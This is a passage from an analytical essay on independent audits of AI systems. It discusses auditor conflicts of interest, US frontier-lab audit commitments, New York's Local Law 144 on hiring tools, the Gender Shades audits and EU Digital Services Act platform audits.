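The usual model for an overseer is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in the US. Congress created it in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed. In 2000, Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from auditing the company and $27 million from other work for it. The law that created the board also stopped auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. The board inspects audits and can punish audit firms. Suppose a similar body rechecked a quarter of AI audits and found every fault the auditors had ignored. In the €240,000 example, the penalty needed to make honesty more profitable than ignoring a fault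 would then fall from €4.8 million to under €1 million.

Brundage and colleagues want such a body for AI, with a programme to accredit auditors. They note that conflicts of interest have persisted in finance despite these reforms. *Outsider Oversight*, Raji and three colleagues' 2022 study of audits in fields such as finance, health and the environment, likewise concluded that audits alone were unlikely to make AI companies accountable. Its main lesson was that an audit's success depends on the surrounding institutions: who selects the auditor, who grants access, who checks the result and who has to act on it.

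Cooling-off periods are harder to copy from finance because there are so few auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on third-party safety evaluation of frontier AI. Where a long break between jobs is impractical, they suggest that a recent employee of the company being audited could join as a subcontractor with a narrow technical task. Many experts in the field also own shares in the companies they would audit, so the paper proposes barring lead auditors from owning such shares directly and requiring everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. It also proposes limiting how much of an auditor's income comes from one client. Other industries often treat 10% or 15% of annual fees as the threshold for concern, but that may be too strict when there are so few frontier companies.

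The paper lists insurers, a fund run by a regulator, a levy on the industry, and businesses that use AI in risky settings as possible sources of payment for audits. Insurers are promising because they lose money if they underestimate a risk, but this incentive applies only to losses they will have to cover. Rejected applicants rarely discover that software marked them down and even more rarely sue, so an insurer might pay for thorough tests of data security at the screening vendor but hardly any tests of bias. A levy combined with randomly assigned auditors would come closest to what worked in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues think there is too little evidence to recommend any one model, though they wanted to see progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

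New York City's law on hiring software defines auditor independence narrowly. It disqualifies auditors who helped develop or use the tool, who work for the employer or the vendor, or who have a financial interest in either. An auditor can still accept a fee from the company under audit and hope to be hired again next year.

### Audits of frontier companies in the US

The US has no federal law that requires audits of frontier AI companies. In September 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. It gave no dates, but in December the companies agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets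 out:

| Deadline | What each company committed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet to check that the company is keeping its commitments |

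The commitments remain voluntary, and as Stan points out, the auditors' work has no deadline. The order is also odd, because the companies are to hire auditors a month before they must have the standards that the auditors would presumably check. An auditor who arrives early might be asked to help write those standards and would then be judging their own advice. The law passed after Enron tried to stop this kind of overlap between advising and auditing.

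The five commitments do not specify how much the auditors may see, who selects them or what they must publish. A company could satisfy the second with a three-week level 1 audit of a single product or with a level 2 audit of its whole safety programme. The agreement is still a real change, because it sets a public date by which outsiders can ask six of the most important AI companies, not including Microsoft and Amazon, for their auditor's name.

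States have so far concentrated on disclosure. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, but the governor vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, became law in 2025. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they use third parties to assess those risks. Their reports on new models must also state how far third-party evaluators were involved, though a developer that used none could comply by saying so.

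These laws also determine which risks companies consider worth auditing. Brundage and colleagues compared SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act with their own list of four risks. Both laws fully cover information security, partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour, and omit harms that develop between people and AI systems, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

### Arguments over wider certification

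Defenders of certification point to industries where it seems to have helped. Underwriters Laboratories built a business on testing consumer products because buyers avoided those without its approval, and American aviation leaders campaigned for federal safety rules in the 1920s because they thought a frightened public would not fly. Brundage and colleagues hope audits could do the same for AI. They also argue that private auditors under public supervision would do better than governments auditing alone, because governments struggle to hire enough specialists and would gain a great deal of power over the industry.

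Many defenders of auditing have a commercial interest in it. UL Solutions, which grew out of Underwriters Laboratories, employs one of the paper's authors. Others work for the evaluators METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, or for the AI Underwriting Company, which has proposed a standard for insuring AI. TÜV AUSTRIA and the large accounting firms would also profit from compulsory audits. This does not make their arguments wrong, and the people who know most about auditing will usually be auditors. But their estimates of the benefits deserve the same scepticism as a vendor's estimate of its own product's accuracy.

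Critics worry that audits are expensive and can give false reassurance. A start-up cannot spend $300,000 on an audit, so compulsory audits of every AI product would favour large companies. Brundage and colleagues accept that small firms might abandon products for this reason, and that a sudden legal requirement could encourage auditors to churn out poor audits. The public also tends to believe that an audit guarantees there is no fraud, though auditors of company accounts have never promised this. Wirecard, a German payments company, received clean audits for years before it admitted in 2020 that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist.

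The cost objection is strongest against full audits of small companies and weakest against narrow tests of services that decide people's livelihoods. A paired test of the screening service needs only 1,000 CVs, a script and a few days of an expert's time. The risk of false comfort is harder to remove, because a customer who looks only for a logo won't read about assurance levels. A certifier could reduce this risk by printing on the certificate which version of the service it tested, for which jobs, on how many CVs, and who paid for the test.

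## What happens after an audit finding

Auditees don't always fix the faults that independent auditors report. In the 2022 survey of auditors, 80% had recommended changes that the auditee never made. Few tools help auditors press for action.

### From finding to change

Suppose an auditor confirms that the invented screening service scores minority names four points too low. Applicants will benefit only if several other people then act on the finding.

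| Step | What should happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The employer learns of the gap | The auditor's contract keeps the report confidential |
| Response | The vendor accepts the finding and puts somebody in charge of it | The vendor disputes the method or blames the model supplier |
| Correction | The vendor removes the gap | The vendor fixes the service only for the names in the test |
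| Re-test | The auditor repeats the test with new names and CVs | Nobody pays for it, or the test is too small |
| Sanction | The employer cancels the contract, or a regulator fines somebody | Nobody has the power, or the penalty costs less than the repair |

A correction normally helps only future applicants. To help past ones, the vendor would have to ask recruiters to reread rejected CVs. The vendor does not know which applicants belong to the minority, so with a cut-off of 60, it could send recruiters the CVs of everyone who scored between 56 and 59.

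The re-test often has to be larger than the original test. The first 500 pairs of CVs were enough to detect a gap of four points. Suppose the vendor promised a gap of at most one point, and 500 new pairs now show a gap of 0.5 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.4 to 1.4, so the auditor cannot confirm that the vendor kept its promise. Confirming it would take about 1,540 pairs with the same gap.

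### Gender Shades and the effect of naming companies

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published Gender Shades, an audit of commercial software that guesses from a photograph whether a face is a man's or a woman's. They tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Gender Shades named the companies and reported that all three products made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women.

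Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first audit had not covered, Amazon and Kairos. The error rates for darker-skinned women were:

| Company | Named in the first audit | First audit | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
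| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

These figures are old, but they are still the best-known evidence that publicity can change a product. All three companies named in the audit released new versions within seven months of it. The comparison shows that their products improved on this test and that a company could remove most of the errors quickly once it tried.

This does not prove that being named caused the improvement. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos earlier, so they may have been improving too, from a worse start. With only five companies, three named at random would have had the three lowest error rates one time in ten, even if naming had no effect. The named companies also knew what the test looked like and could have tuned their software to it. Testing with a second set of photographs would have helped to reveal this. Publicity still seems the most likely explanation, because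 all three companies acted fast and improved most for the group the audit had highlighted, although that group also had the most room for improvement.

The audit may also have influenced other testers. According to *Outsider Oversight*, NIST's regular tests of facial recognition had for years not measured differences between demographic groups, so they missed that the software could misidentify Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as it did white men. In 2020 IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition, and Amazon suspended police use of its product. Both companies acted during mass protests against police violence, so the audits can be only part of the reason.

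Companies can also use a good result to distract from other problems. *Outsider Oversight* gives the example of Clearview AI, which cited a civil-liberties organisation's test method when advertising perfect accuracy across all demographic groups, while facing legal action over how it had collected its face photographs. In *Actionable Auditing Revisited*, Raji and Buolamwini (2023) returned to their study and still found it difficult to turn audits into accountability.

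Publicly naming a company works best when it has a reputation to lose and outsiders can test its product. The screening vendor meets neither condition, because most applicants have never heard of it and only paying employers can submit CVs.

### What New York's Local Law 144 requires

New York City has tried to require audits and public disclosure of their results. Under Local Law 144, an employer may not use an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates that it uses the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since 5 July 2023.

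The auditor calculates impact ratios only by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, not by age or disability. For tools that give scores, the auditor compares how often each group scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, so the employer in the invented example could post its ratio of 0.75 and keep using the service. But other discrimination laws would still apply, and a rejected applicant could use the posted figure as evidence.

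Employers also decide whether the law covers them. The law applies if they rely on the tool's output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule other conclusions. Outsiders cannot see how much weight an employer gives each criterion. An employer that counts the screening score for 40% of its decision, and experience and qualifications for 30% each, needs an audit. If it instead counts experience for 40% and the score for 30%, and never lets the score overrule a recruiter, it does not need one, although the software is the same.

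The rules also leave much of the audit's content open. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that they do not specify whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole decision process around it. An employer may also leave out data from certain periods if it discloses the omission.

### Why a missing audit need not be a violation

In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for evidence that 391 employers were complying. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, looking through its website and job advertisements as an applicant might. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that the researchers confirmed 18 posted audits and 13 notices to candidates.

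The students found no posted audit for 95% of the employers, but the study cannot show how many of these employers broke the law. An employer may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or may have posted the audit somewhere the students did not look. It may also be breaking the law because it has never heard of it, is still looking for an auditor, or has an audit that it prefers to keep private. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance".

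The compliance rate can't be calculated without knowing how many employers the law covers. Of the 391 employers, 267 were advertising jobs in New York, and 14 of those had posted audits. The rate would be 100% if only those 14 used a tool within the law's scope, but 7% if 200 did. The researchers emailed the employers to ask, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs to comply. That may be a success for the law, but a student looking for a posted audit could not tell it from a violation.

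The posted results were suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. Auditors said in interviews that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail that rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. Wright and colleagues explain why a lawyer might advise a client not to post. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single violation, whereas publishing a bad ratio exposes the employer to a discrimination lawsuit that could cost far more. An employer that sees a 5% chance of paying the maximum fine for a year would expect to lose about $27,000 by not posting.

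### What the auditors said

Groves and colleagues (2024) conducted those interviews for *Auditing Work*, speaking to 16 auditors and other experts in the second half of 2023. Most liked the purpose of the law but did not think it worked well. The law puts duties on employers, but vendors often hold the data, and some were reluctant to hand it over. One auditor called the vendor "our only adversarial" party. The same auditor said the guidance on choosing data was so loose that an auditor acting in bad faith could pick rows that gave excellent results.

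Clients often resisted the findings. One auditor compared their reactions to the stages of grief, with clients first insisting that they must have supplied the wrong data. Some clients thought they could not be biased because they did not record ethnicity or gender. One had no data on gender and assumed that half its applicants were women because about half the population is.

The participants did not agree on what an auditor is. Some prepared companies for an audit, some calculated the ratios, some advised on how to reduce bias, and some certified other people's audits. A few employers had another department do the work and described that as independent. Advising clients may weaken an auditor's independence, but because this law does not require employers to fix what an audit finds, such advice is one of the few ways a finding leads to a repair.

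### A later and larger check

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours searching for every audit available up to early November 2024 and found 116, in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This figure measures something different from the one in the earlier study, where the results looked better. One audit can contain dozens of ratios, and a single low one, which in a small group may be due to chance, is enough to put the audit among the 53%.

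The more serious problem is the quality of the data. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how the impact ratios could change if all the unknown applicants belonged to one group. Suppose a tool selects 40% of group A and 170 of 500 people (34%) in group B, which gives an impact ratio of 0.85. If another 100 applicants of unknown ethnicity all belong to group B, the ratio falls to 0.71 if the tool rejected them all (170/600) and rises to 1.13 if it selected them all (270/600). Under the extreme assumption that all the unknown applicants belong to one group, 70% of the ratios in the audits could be below 0.8. If the unknown applicants resemble the known ones in ethnicity and sex, 28% could be.

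Some reports used no real applicants. The law allows "test data" when there is too little real data, and at least one auditor generated applicants' scores at random. Random scores put about half of every group above the median, so the impact ratios come out close to 1 however the tool scores real applicants.

Others used data pooled from several employers or jobs, which can hide disparities. Suppose 100 people from each group apply for each of two jobs. For the office job, the tool selects 50 from group A and 30 from group B, a ratio of 0.6. For the warehouse job, it does the reverse, selecting 30 from A and 50 from B. In the pooled data, it selects 80 of 200 from each group, so the ratio is 1. Such cases may occur in practice. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports on a Stanford study of tools that passed bias audits but still discriminated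 by race and role.

### Enforcement in New York

As of 2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review that called the city's first two years of enforcement ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The city relied on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to its hotline never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

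The department agreed to most of the recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a department with a bigger budget, more staff, a new research division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who counts algorithmic decisions among his early priorities. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that the city's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. However, stricter enforcement of Local Law 144 would mainly produce more and better paperwork, because the department can fine an employer for failing to post an audit but not for posting a bad one.

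Illinois instead prohibits the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and requires employers to give notice when they use it, under amendments in force since January 2026 (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). A rejected applicant still needs evidence of discrimination, which an audit could supply.

### Yearly audits of large platforms in the EU

Unlike New York's law, the EU's Digital Services Act requires companies to respond to the audit. It covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. AI systems produce most of the feeds and search results on these services. Each company must pay for an independent audit every year. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* notes that auditors must judge compliance with "a reasonable level of assurance", and that the audit requirement helps create a new auditing industry.

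Established accounting firms did much of the first round of audits, and the reports came out in late 2024. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examines four of them, including EY's on Facebook and Instagram and KPMG's on TikTok.

An audit under the EU's Digital Services Act ends in an opinion that is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" (*Auditing Recommender Systems*, 2023). Under the EU's detailed rules, a negative conclusion on any one obligation makes the overall opinion negative. If a platform had 50 obligations and an independent 95% chance of meeting each, it would meet all of them only about 8% of the time. A negative opinion can mean one failure or 30, so readers need to see the conclusion on each obligation.

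Unless the audit opinion is positive, the auditor recommends specific measures and a timeframe. The platform must take the measures necessary to implement them, as *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) explains. It has a month to adopt a written plan, in which it can refuse a recommendation if it gives reasons and describes what it will do instead. The plan shows only what the platform intends to change, so the next year's auditor, or outsiders who run their own tests, must check whether users' feeds actually changed.

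Researchers criticize the auditors for not looking deeply enough. *Beyond the Checkbox* argues that audits should examine the algorithms themselves. For example, the Act entitles users of the largest platforms to a feed that is not based on profiling. An auditor can confirm that the setting exists by looking at the menu. To find out whether it works, the auditor could create two accounts with different viewing histories, switch profiling off in both, and check whether their feeds still differ in ways that reflect those histories.

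*Doing Audits Right?* (2025) focuses on sampling and the legal analysis of content. Auditors need both to estimate how much illegal material a platform misses. If one post in 1,000 is illegal, a random sample of 5,000 posts contains about five illegal ones. If the platform missed two of those five, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate runs from 5% to 85%, which is nearly useless. The auditor would need a sample of hundreds of thousands of posts, or one that deliberately includes more suspicious posts. Lawyers would also have to decide which posts are illegal.

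The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, and that threat probably makes platforms take audits more seriously. But its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, came from an investigation it had opened before the first audit reports appeared.

### Which audits lead to accountability

*AI auditing* (Birhane and colleagues, 2024) reviewed audits by academics, regulators, journalists and others, and found that only some led to accountability. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) draws two lessons from the review. Audits outside academia often lead to significant sanctions and changes, as when the UK's data protection regulator fined TikTok in 2023 for misusing children's data. And an auditor should decide at the start what the audit is meant to achieve, as well as how to measure the system.

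The second lesson is good advice for anyone planning an audit. The first is harder to interpret, because regulators can impose fines, which academics cannot do, and tend to investigate companies they already suspect. Academics who copied a regulator's methods would not get the same results.

The three regimes differ in just these respects:

| | Gender Shades | Local Law 144 | Digital Services Act |
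|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Auditors name the companies | Employers post summaries on their own websites | Platforms publish the report and their response, without confidential parts |
| Legal force | None | The audit is compulsory, but no result is illegal under this law | The audit and a response are compulsory, with large fines for breaking the Act |
| Access | Black-box | Whatever data the employer and vendor supply | Platforms must give auditors the data they need |
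| Deadline for correction | None | None | A month to respond; the auditor recommends a timeframe for each measure |

Gender Shades had the least access and no legal force, but it has the clearest evidence of improved products. Its auditors chose what to test, published the results and repeated the test. In New York, the employer can influence what is tested, what is published and whether the test is repeated. The Digital Services Act appears strongest because it requires a response to each recommendation, but that helps little if the auditor never ran the test that would have found the fault. None of these audits obliges a company to go back to the people its system has already harmed.

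### False assurance or a first attempt

Birhane and colleagues warn of "audit-washing", in which powerful organisations use audits to look accountable without being so. In one example from New York, a vendor quoted by Gerchick and colleagues wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", though the public version of the audit gave no group sizes. In another, an auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when the ethnicity or sex of most applicants was unknown. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

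The more often biased tools pass an audit, the less a pass should reassure a buyer. Suppose half of all tools are biased, and an audit passes 95% of the fair ones and 80% of the biased ones. A tool that passes still has a 46% chance of being biased, only slightly below the original 50%. If the audit passed only 20% of biased tools, the chance would drop to 17%. A buyer who mistakes the first kind of audit for the second may stop asking questions, and would then be worse off than a buyer who saw no audit.

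The opposing argument is that nobody gets auditing right the first time. One of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed called Local Law 144 "the first pancake", which is always awful but has to be made before the later ones can improve. There is some evidence for this. Auditors reported that clients had begun to document their AI systems in one place, and that ordinary staff had come to feel they should have a say in how their company used AI. Researchers also had to see real audits to find out what was wrong with them. Gerchick and colleagues based their recommendations, such as a central public archive and a ban on overwriting old reports, on 116 attempts.

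These benefits go mostly to auditors, companies and lawmakers, while applicants are harmed by the false assurance. The argument for imperfect audits is therefore convincing only if somebody checks the audits and then changes the rules. In New York, outside researchers started checking within months, but the Comptroller's review came almost two and a half years after enforcement began. In the meantime, a city could prevent some of the harm by forbidding vendors to describe an impact-ratio calculation as proof that a tool is unbiased, and by requiring every summary to state how many applicants the auditor had to leave out.
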